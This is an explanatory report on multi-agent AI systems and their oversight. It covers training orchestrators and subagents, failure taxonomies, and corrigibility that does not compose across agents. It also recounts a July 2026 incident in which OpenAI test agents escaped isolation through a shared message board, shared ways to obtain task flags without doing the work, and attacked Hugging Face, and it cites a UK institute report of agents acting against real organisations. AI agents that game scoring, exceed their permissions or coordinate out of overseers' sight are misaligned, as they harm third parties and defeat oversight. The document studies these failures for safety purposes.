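In the MONA team's loan experiment, a model learned to sway a frozen decision-maker, which suggests that an orchestrator could learn to exploit frozen subagents. Moonshot's report describes nothing similar in K2.5.

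An orchestrator may also adapt to the particular subagents it trained with. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators, which directed subagents from a common pool on eight kinds of task and could not use tools themselves. K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. K2.5's average accuracy was 32.8%, below three other open models that scored about 40%. These results would be expected if training had given K2.5 a habit of launching subagents that works better with familiar subagents than with new ones. The test can't establish this, because its software and rules also differed from Moonshot's. An AI judge rated combining the subagents' results as the weakest skill across all the models, and checking individual subagents can't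 catch mistakes made at that stage.

Some developers freeze the other side. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes subagents that learn to serve a frozen main model. One trained searcher earns the difference that its documents make:

reward = accuracy with the searcher's documents − accuracy with an ordinary search.

The survey argues that this gives the searcher an incentive to provide good documents. More exactly, it rewards the searcher for the documents' effect on one particular reader. Quality and effect mostly coincide when the developers know the correct answers. When a fallible judge supplies the score, the searcher has the same incentive as the searcher that leaves untidy studies out of the iron report.

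The more recent *From Delegation to Coordination*, from November 2026, trains the main agent and its subagents together and divides the team's credit according to what each subagent's report contributed. If that division is accurate, it addresses Moonshot's complaint about credit. Training the subagents also means that the developers' earlier tests no longer describe them.

### When one model plays every role

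Shared weights make subagents dependent on one another even when they exchange no messages. The closest evidence concerns a single model's visible reasoning and final answer. Developers had hoped that if they never scored the reasoning, the model would have no reason to hide bad intentions in it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) found that scoring only the answer can still make the reasoning less informative.

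Training a model to give answers that a judge approves can also make its reasoning look harmless, even though the judge never reads the reasoning. This can happen in two ways. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so if harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to approved answers, training reinforces that reasoning.

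Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each. One uses two models with separate weights, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so that training on presentation affects only the answer model. The other applies the judge's penalty only to the answer, while the task reward still applies to both the reasoning and the answer. They report that these remedies balanced readable reasoning and task performance better than ordinary training did.

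In a team with shared weights, a subagent's working notes are in much the same position as a single model's reasoning. If developers penalise the summariser for reports that alarm the doctor, the searcher may write less alarming notes too, because both are the same model. Even with separate weights, the penalty could affect the searcher through the joint reward, since bland notes lead to bland reports. This extends the finding from one model to several. An experiment could test it by training only the summariser's role and observing how the searcher's notes change.

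Frozen subagents avoid both effects while they stay frozen. But Moonshot's report describes the subagents in its tests as based on K2.5. If that means the finished model, they include any changes that learning to orchestrate made to its weights, and they differ from the subagents used in its training.

### What companies disclose

Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, treats Moonshot as the clearest public case of a company training a model to coordinate others. By then Moonshot had raised its limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps with Kimi K2.6, and *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a larger successor in July. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, and Anthropic has described 16 copies of Claude building a compiler together. The survey found that the public documents for both products describe how the agents are arranged but not whether they learned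 to coordinate through reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI does discuss its own multi-agent training in its account of the July 2026 incident.

An outsider therefore can't tell which of the four conditions a commercial team is likely to meet. That would require knowing whether the orchestrator and subagents share weights, which agents were updated during training, and whose success each was rewarded for.

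## Agent pipelines that fail without any further training

Many agent teams use finished models that nobody trains to work together. Their weights stay fixed, so they can adapt only through what they read and remember while running, such as instructions, shared files and one another's messages. If such a team fails, joint training can't be the cause, which leaves the task, the models' shared habits, the pipeline's design and the agents' effects on each other.

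### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (full records of what agents wrote and did) from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts read about 150 traces and described the failures they saw, without starting from a fixed list. Annotators then labelled the same traces separately and revised the definitions until they largely agreed (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model labelled the full set, and its kappa with the experts was 0.77.

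| Group | Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Abandoning the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
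| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Incorrect checks | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Most of these failures have little to do with the four conditions. An agent that repeats finished steps or doesn't know when to stop needs better instructions or better software around it. An agent that acts against its own reasoning would probably do so even if it worked alone.

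Four kinds of failure come closer to hidden dependencies: abandoning a role, not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information. Together they make up about 11% of the failures. In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone app had the information that the login name had to be a phone number. The supervising agent kept trying something else without asking, and the phone agent never told it. Someone who reads the whole trace can see what went wrong, but an overseer who checks each agent's messages separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

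Most failures in the verification group are cases of weak checking. For example, one team's checker approved a chess program after checking only that the code compiled, not that it followed the rules of chess. However, the labels don't show why a check was wrong. A checker with vague instructions and a checker that shares the programmer's blind spot both count as incorrect checks, so the 9.1% may include correlated errors that the taxonomy doesn't label separately.

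Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix two of the systems without changing the underlying model. One was ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. Its success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4% when the researchers defined the roles more strictly, and to 40.6% when they made the agents repeat the review until the chief technology officer approved. In the other system, which solved mathematics problems, better instructions raised accuracy with GPT-4 from 84.75% to 89.75%, but a new arrangement of agents raised it only to 85.50%. Since the models stayed the same, bad design explains part of the failure, but ChatDev still failed on most of the programming tasks after both repairs.

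In all of these systems, the agents shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that hold private information. Each of these agents keeps its own context, so the classification has no counterpart to repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations, which make up about a fifth of Cemri and colleagues' failures. It includes other failures instead, such as when one agent has an ability that the team needs but the others never discover it.

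### When agents agree too early

A more recent taxonomy, from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on how agents affect each other through communication. Open models answered questions in rounds, and each agent could revise its answer after reading the others'. These agents were supposed to cooperate, unlike the prover and the estimator. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round. To validate it, annotators described the errors in 200 failed runs before seeing the categories, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of its detailed labels.

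Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed runs. A group that ends on a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct it, so the comparison with 500 successful runs is more useful than this figure.

| Error | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
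| Keeping a wrong interpretation of the question | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning was equally common in successful and failed runs, so an overseer who read each agent's messages for bad reasoning would have flagged both at about the same rate. The runs differed in how the group handled its mistakes, which isn't a property of any single message.

Many failures began in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Groups recovered from a wrong initial majority in about a third of cases and abandoned a correct one in about 9%. When only a minority of agents started with the right answer, the group overruled them more than twice as often as they changed the outcome.

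The doctor's three reviewers shared a blind spot before they started work. Pitre and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers who start with different errors can also come to share one by talking, so their final votes may not be independent even if their first votes were. An overseer could guard against this by collecting each reviewer's verdict before the reviewers see one another's, and counting only those verdicts as separate evidence.

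Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, but increasing the number of agents from three to seven brought no significant improvement. Faulty reasoning was less common with seven agents, but the group suppressed correct minority answers more often. All the agents were open models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters, so stronger models may discuss more sensibly.

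### Facts that don't reach the decision

Tests of much stronger models show a related problem. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and these showed that the other option was right. The agents could discuss everything before they voted.

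Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 trials. Groups of the other Claude models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from a single coin toss for the whole group. One agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the question was easy. Groups did worse because the facts were divided among agents who did not mention what they alone knew, or gave way when the others seemed to agree. Psychologists have found the same pattern in groups of people.

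Local checks can miss this kind of failure. If the iron report were set up this way, four searchers might each read many of the same small, favourable studies plus one part of a large trial that found no effect. Each searcher's notes could be accurate, and each could reasonably conclude from its own reading that iron helps. The overseer would find each searcher's work sound even though the conclusion was false. Dividing the trial creates the risk, but agents that pressed their unusual evidence would overcome it, as the Mythos 5 groups usually did.

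Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured the cost of dividing work among agents in more ordinary settings. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several people need something from one limited resource:

- Researchers share an overnight budget for AI use that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers try to get their fixes into a product before a deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a clinic whose calendar is already full.
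- Friends or colleagues place a group food order or book a trip.

In each scenario, they compared one agent acting for everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could send each other messages. They tested up to five models, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement. These are the results for two Claude models:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
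|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Product deadline (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders, one person made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

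The causes differed between settings. In the research budget setting, no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size.

At the clinic, each patient's details sometimes arrived over several calls. Among the urgent patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book under these conditions, some agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of cases. In 57%, the agent making the last decision had them all and still didn't act on them. Opus 5 teams also did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), although they could still read shared patient notes.

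A log that records a message as sent can mislead an overseer, because it doesn't show whether the other agent had read it. In the group orders, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed runs, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67%. It kept to the request 56–68% of the time when it had received it before ordering, compared with 19–36% when it hadn't. Paliskara and colleagues therefore made the software block an order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed cases with Opus 5, 73.1% succeeded with this change and 45.5% without it.

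Much of this loss came from bad design, since small changes to rules and software recovered a large part of it. With stricter instructions about urgent bookings, the Opus 5 clinic teams reached 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent, though a fair comparison would give the single agent the same instructions. The agents also served people with different interests, whereas an orchestrator's subagents work on one task. A well-run pipeline could therefore do better than these figures.

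Coding teams show a similar loss even when they do share a task. In *CooperBench*, a test based on real software projects, success fell by 30% on average when agents worked together instead of alone. One reason was that agents broke their promises to each other, so a plan the overseer had approved was poor evidence of what they would do.

### Identical agents make identical choices

Agents' choices can also be correlated when the agents exchange nothing. Anthropic ran an experiment in which it asked agents to build a game together. In an early version, 30 copies of a model started at the same time, and each had to name a branch, a separate line of work on the code. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents wrote short stories on any subject they liked, and several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

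A repeated title does no harm, but it shows how strongly one model's choices can coincide despite many alternatives. The same tendency causes problems when agents share a limited resource. Agents managing jobs on a shared system all decided to request access up to 30 times per second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Testing a single agent would not have revealed the problem, because any one agent could have used that tactic without much trouble.

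Shared habits are one possible explanation for why competing agents coordinated their prices in another experiment. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, with the same wholesale cost, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

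In the second case, the sellers coordinated through an interface that was closed in the sense used here, since an overseer could see everything that passed between them. If a seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to follow, it profits through their behaviour, and the separate-incentives condition fails. But copies of one model might also pick the same price because they reason the same way. Mixing different models, or hiding the listings for a few rounds, would help distinguish these explanations. Collusion isn't inevitable in such games, since the bidders in the MONA team's auctions tried taking turns and then went back to competing.

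### Teams that do better than separate agents

Interaction can also make a team more capable. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a team organised in phases solved 78%.

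Lattimer and colleagues designed the phases to counter early agreement. Agents that work together tend to settle on one line of reasoning and stay there, so the system first explores alternatives, then has a team check each promising answer. This fits Pitre and colleagues' finding that agents benefit from each other's criticism in the second round of a discussion, once they have produced different ideas to criticise.

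The three results are 8, 13 and 18 out of 23 problems. The gap between independent agents and the phased team is unlikely to be chance, but the five-problem gap between the two kinds of team could be. The best structure also varied with the task. In a separate programming test, choosing between one group of ten agents and several smaller teams changed the results by up to 13 percentage points.

Anthropic also found a team useful for finding security flaws. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. Working this way, copies of Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents with assigned places to look found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's discoveries were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods used about the same number of tokens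 per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods would find more than either alone.

Looking for flaws is easy to divide among agents, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' work. Building a game is harder to divide, and when Anthropic's agents built games, older models often produced conflicting changes that nobody merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. This is arguably the better outcome for an overseer, since separate work is easier to check separately. Only Sonnet 5 did substantial work on shared files and also had a high rate of merged changes. All the games were poor, however, so neither way of working was enough to make a good product.

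These results fit a wider pattern in which the effect of using more agents depends on the task. According to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*, effects in 180 controlled experiments ranged from an 81% improvement to a 70% decline. Interaction between agents doesn't necessarily make a team fail, and a team's success rate doesn't show whether an overseer can rely on checks of its parts.

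### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

A team of agents might be unsafe even if every agent passes a safety test alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that this can happen with corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee and stop it.

Their work extends a simple model with one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, or wait and let the person decide whether it should. If the action would be worth u to the person, and the agent is unsure what u is, acting gives E[u] on average. A person who judges correctly will stop the action whenever u is negative, so waiting gives E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than E[u]. An agent that cares about the person's interests and trusts their judgement therefore has a reason to wait.

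With several agents, the value of waiting also depends on what the others do. Suppose two shopping agents want the last item on sale for two different customers. The item is equally likely to be worth 3 to both customers or −1 to both. An agent on its own would get 1 on average by buying at once and 1.5 by asking its customer first, so it asks. Now let the two agents compete, with each getting the item half the time if they do the same thing:

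| | Other agent asks first | Other agent buys at once |
|---|---|---|
| This agent asks first | 0.75 | 0 |
| This agent buys at once | 1 | 0.5 |

Buying at once is better for each agent, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip the question and average 0.5, although both would have done better if both had asked. Each agent would pass a corrigibility test if tested alone, and only its situation has changed, not its values.

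Agrawal and colleagues conclude that corrigibility is not compositional, meaning that a group of corrigible agents may not itself be corrigible. They identify conditions under which this happens, but their result doesn't imply that every such group will resist control. The shopping example relies on competition, which a designer could remove by making both agents wait for one decision.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) found that models that behaved as intended alone did so less reliably in teams. The experiments compared single agents with teams on two software projects (a news recommender and a system for prioritising patients with sepsis) and on ten tasks that involved writing consulting proposals. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat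 it as somebody else's.

This could happen in the iron report. The searcher notices that a supplement maker funded one of the trials and assumes that the checker will mention it. The checker was asked only to compare the summary with the studies, so it does only that. The doctor never hears about the funding, even though no agent made an error in its own subtask.

Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system reliably closed the gap, and so did having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements. Having agents criticise each other's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably close it. The two successful measures work by assigning a job that the original division of labour left out, which suggests that bad design was a major cause of the gap. Making one agent responsible also requires an agent that can understand the whole system well enough to judge it,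 and there may not be one for the largest tasks.

Agents given conflicting tasks can start to sabotage each other. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. Each instruction was harmless on its own, but the agents took one another for saboteurs and began to kill each other's processes, lock each other out and disguise their own code. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled. The contradictory instructions were a design fault, but the escalation came from how the agents interpreted each other's actions.

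### A test for coordination

An overseer would like to know how much the agents in a team depend on each other without reading and interpreting every message. Riedl (2025) presents a test based on information theory in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. The test compares how well several agents' combined behaviour predicts what comes next with how well each agent's behaviour predicts it alone.

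For two agents, X₁ and X₂, and a later outcome, Y, the information that the pair provides splits into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

Redundancy is the information an observer can get from either agent alone, and the unique parts are the information available from only one of them. Synergy is the information an observer can get only by looking at both.

Suppose each of the two agents independently writes 0 or 1 at random, and Y is 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. Either number alone gives no information about Y, but the two together determine it, so there is one bit of synergy and nothing else. An overseer who examined the agents separately would learn nothing about Y. If instead both agents write the same random number and Y equals that number, there is one bit of redundancy, and the second agent adds no information to the first.

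*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes how Riedl applied this to groups of ten agents, using GPT-4.1 and other models. The agents each guessed a number and together had to hit a hidden target. They didn't know the group's size or the others' guesses, and were told only whether the group was too high or too low. Some groups had plain instructions. In others, each agent had a persona, and some of these groups were also told to think about what the other agents might do.

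The plain groups showed strong synergy over time but little alignment towards the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups did better when they had both (interaction coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). This makes sense because agents need a common aim as well as different roles. If all ten raise their guesses by the same amount after hearing "too low", the group overshoots.

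The test is attractive for oversight because it works on a record of behaviour, even when the agents' messages are private or they exchange none. A rise in synergy after some change could alert an overseer that agents had become more dependent on each other, but it wouldn't show whether the dependence was harmful or how it arose. Riedl's agents had no channel between them and were connected only by common feedback. The test also needs many rounds with outcomes that are easy to quantify, which a guessing game provides but a team writing one report a week doesn't.

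### What to test again after an update

Bensalem and colleagues want developers to re-estimate a system's probabilities whenever a model changes, and Ghanem wants the same done for the correlation between a builder and its verifier. The experiments with finished models support this advice and suggest that retesting only the updated component is not enough.

A more capable model doesn't reliably make a team of agents safer. Jones found no clear trend in the gap between single agents and teams as models became more capable. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another. Developers who replaced an older model with Mythos Preview could not have predicted the effect on their agent team from its scores alone.

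Repairs may also fail to carry over from one model to another. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, three different sets of instructions worked almost equally well for Opus 5. For Sonnet 5, one of them raised success to 91.8%, while a version with one instruction replaced reached only 82.9%. A developer who tuned the instructions for one model would need to check them again for the other.

A useful retest would run the whole team on the same tasks with the old component and then the new one, keeping everything else fixed, including the agents' stored notes. If the new component does better alone but the team does worse, the problem is in how the components work together. Tasks with facts divided among the agents are especially worth including, because one agent with all the facts can be nearly perfect on a task where a team of its copies does worse than a coin toss.

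Memory makes it harder to know when to retest agents. A developer knows when a model is replaced, but agents that keep notes change a little with every task, so old test results can stop applying without a new release. In Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment, a note from a fictitious agent in a shared folder was enough to start some models communicating. Agent teams with lasting memory therefore need tests at regular intervals as well as after updates, with one run that starts with the accumulated notes and one that starts without them. If only the first run goes wrong, the cause is probably something the agents wrote down.

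## The July 2026 OpenAI incident, where isolated agents found each other

In the previous experiments, researchers put the finished models into groups. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each on its own test task, and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had set up inside a shared software service, and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

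Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, which a longer technical report describes in full. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three researchers from METR (an independent evaluator) and Redwood Research (a safety research group).

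The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures hacking ability. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were not subagents in the usual sense, because nobody had split a larger job between them. But OpenAI relied on them being separated, as overseers do in task decomposition, whenever it treated a run as evidence of what one agent could do alone.

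### From a note in May to an attack in July

The board had a predecessor, which agents started during training two months earlier.

- *12 May.* An agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in the package service, which supplies agents with software to install. It read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own.
- *Late May.* An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
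- *27 June.* A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- *4–7 July.* Heavy use by agents brought the package service down. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access, replaced the service and resumed testing. The replacement erased the board.
- *8 July.* New agents that were stuck on their tasks set up another board.
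- *10–13 July.* Agents found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and worked their way into the company's systems. Activity peaked on 11 July.
- *19–21 July.* Another alert led OpenAI to the agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed or did not act on many of these signs. The dependency between agents was hidden from some overseers but not others. Some staff had known about the board since May. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered, so they allowed testing to resume as if the agents were still separate.

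### Pooled answers and a shared mistake

OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and treated each run as a separate trial. Independence matters a great deal to what such trials are worth. If the results of any two runs have correlation ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,200 runs, a correlation of only 0.05 reduces this to about 20. Neither investigation estimated the real correlation, but the board gave agents many ways to raise it. Some agents had exactly the same task as others and formed teams to work on it.

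Within hours, the agents on the board had a general way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scoring would have accepted these flags. A high score from such runs would have reflected the information on the board and given OpenAI very little evidence of what one agent could do.

Most of the agents didn't simply submit the flag, because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got it. The belief came from the published ExploitGym paper, but OpenAI's version of ExploitGym made no such check. Copies of one model might well misread the same paper in the same way, and the mistake spread through the board to agents that had not read it. Some agents kept working for days after they had the right answer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew largely out of their attempts to learn about the nonexistent check.

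### Helping strangers at one's own expense

The agents soon divided the work. Some looked for credentials, some built shared tools and others coordinated. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

Agents that had nearly used up their budgets volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks and whose results only other agents would see. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant to volunteer. Others pressed it, and it decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

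The separate-incentives condition formally held, since OpenAI scored each agent on its own task and gave no credit for helping another. The agents helped each other anyway, so separate scores are not enough if agents are already disposed to cooperate. However, the sacrifices were smaller than they look, because many of the volunteers believed they could no longer succeed at their own tasks.

Agents also took goals and permission from each other. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined in.

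A few agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none did.

An overseer therefore can't count 700 decisions to take part as 700 separate judgements. Copies of one model tend to choose alike even when they cannot communicate, and these copies were also reading one another's reasons. Still, the 90% figure probably overstates the board's influence. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 were a small, unrepresentative minority of the agents OpenAI launched. To measure the board's effect, researchers could restart agents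 from just before they first read it and show the messages to only half of them.

### What METR and Redwood could check

Most of what is known about the agents' conduct comes from METR's investigation. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the analysis to 7–13 July. METR says the official window started on 26 June, but nearly all of its data date from 7 July or later.

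The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and do not vouch for its claims. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well the safeguards worked.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of Sol, and the rest were copies of the internal model. In one case, a Sol reviewer failed to make clear that an agent had deceived Hugging Face about a code submission. The investigators asked a second Sol reviewer to check, and it wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the submission.

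The doctor with the iron report faces the same difficulty when the checker is a second run of the summariser. METR says that its reviewers made errors, that their accounts may be too charitable or may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated, and that it cannot rule out deliberate deception. Its counts of messages are therefore more reliable than its account of motives. For example, its reviewers labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. They labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it and 21 as wanting to help their peers, but nobody had time to inspect the labels in detail.

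### Did training teach the agents to do this?

On some training tasks, OpenAI's models can start subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate. Typically, one agent left a file as a reminder to itself, and a second agent found it and inferred that another agent was there. OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating carried over from the tasks that had the tool, and says that training then reinforced the improvised communication.

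The main evidence is a review of the models' recorded reasoning during one training run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI's summary reports that severe forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose over the run. The technical report says the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, so a larger share of it was severe. Reinforcement would explain this change. The first board might also explain it if it was filling up during the same run, because agents that found it later would have had more to read and pass on.

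The July agents also came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. Erasing the board removed the notes but not whatever the model had learned from using them. Agents were communicating again within about a day of the restart. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had set up a smaller one five hours earlier. That the agents started two boards independently suggests a general tendency in the model or the situation rather than one agent's chance idea.

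But METR's description of that founder shows that an agent could decide to seek help from other agents by ordinary reasoning. It had concluded that its task was impossible, saw that other agents were using the same service, and worked out that it could ask them for help. A capable model might do that without having trained in a team. In Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment, whether models used an optional message board varied by developer, so something in developers' training probably matters, but the experiment can't identify what.

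A direct test would compare two versions of a model in the same environment, one trained with the collaboration tool and one without. OpenAI has reported no such comparison. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the cases behind the trend. On this evidence, training in teams probably contributed, but it is unclear how much.

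The case is stronger for another learned habit. OpenAI found that some agents had earned reward in training by getting around broken or restricted environments, for instance by gaining access to systems outside their task. This behavior became more common during the run. An agent with this habit is more likely to explore a package service, whether or not it expects to find other agents there.

### A shared service, missing safeguards and broken tasks

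The closed interface had a hole before any agent learned to use it. METR understands that the package service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and agents could see one another's package requests before any of them had written a message. Until July, OpenAI also gave many agents the same login, so they could post to the first board without exploiting any vulnerability. Models with frozen weights and no experience of teamwork would have had the same opportunity. Without this bad design, there would have been no board in the package service, whatever the agents had learned.

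OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a later test, the product software and instructions cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The test measured attacks on systems, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have stopped writing to each other.

OpenAI's automated monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests either. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after refining its monitoring techniques with the incident in mind, so the figure may be too optimistic. But the agents wrote about the board so freely in their reasoning that almost anyone reading the transcripts would have noticed the dependency, and nobody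 was assigned to read them.

Broken tasks gave agents a reason to look for help. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever found a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board discussions.

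Not all unsolved tasks are impossible, and models may have solved some tasks that cannot be done as intended. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be done with the intended flaw. If that estimate is right, models had already found correct answers to at least 70 such tasks by some other route.

The 93% figure is the best single piece of evidence about what triggered the agents' behavior. It explains why they looked for a way out, but not why they then spent their remaining effort on other agents' tasks. A learned disposition to cooperate and the influence of the board itself are better candidate explanations for that.

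### The UK institute's report on Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes a second case from the same month. In ten of 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most came from a single Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which failed when a human maintainer refused the code.

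One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. The institute had treated its runs as separate too, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could leave messages for each other without breaking out of anything.

The causes overlap with those at OpenAI. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions, so bad prompts do not fully explain the behavior. The institute warns that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions.

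The case matters for the question of learning because OpenAI's training can't explain what Mythos 5 did. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way. If so, both cases could have the same cause. If not, agents may learn to cooperate like this through more general training, which would make such cooperation harder to prevent.

### Drexler's conditions

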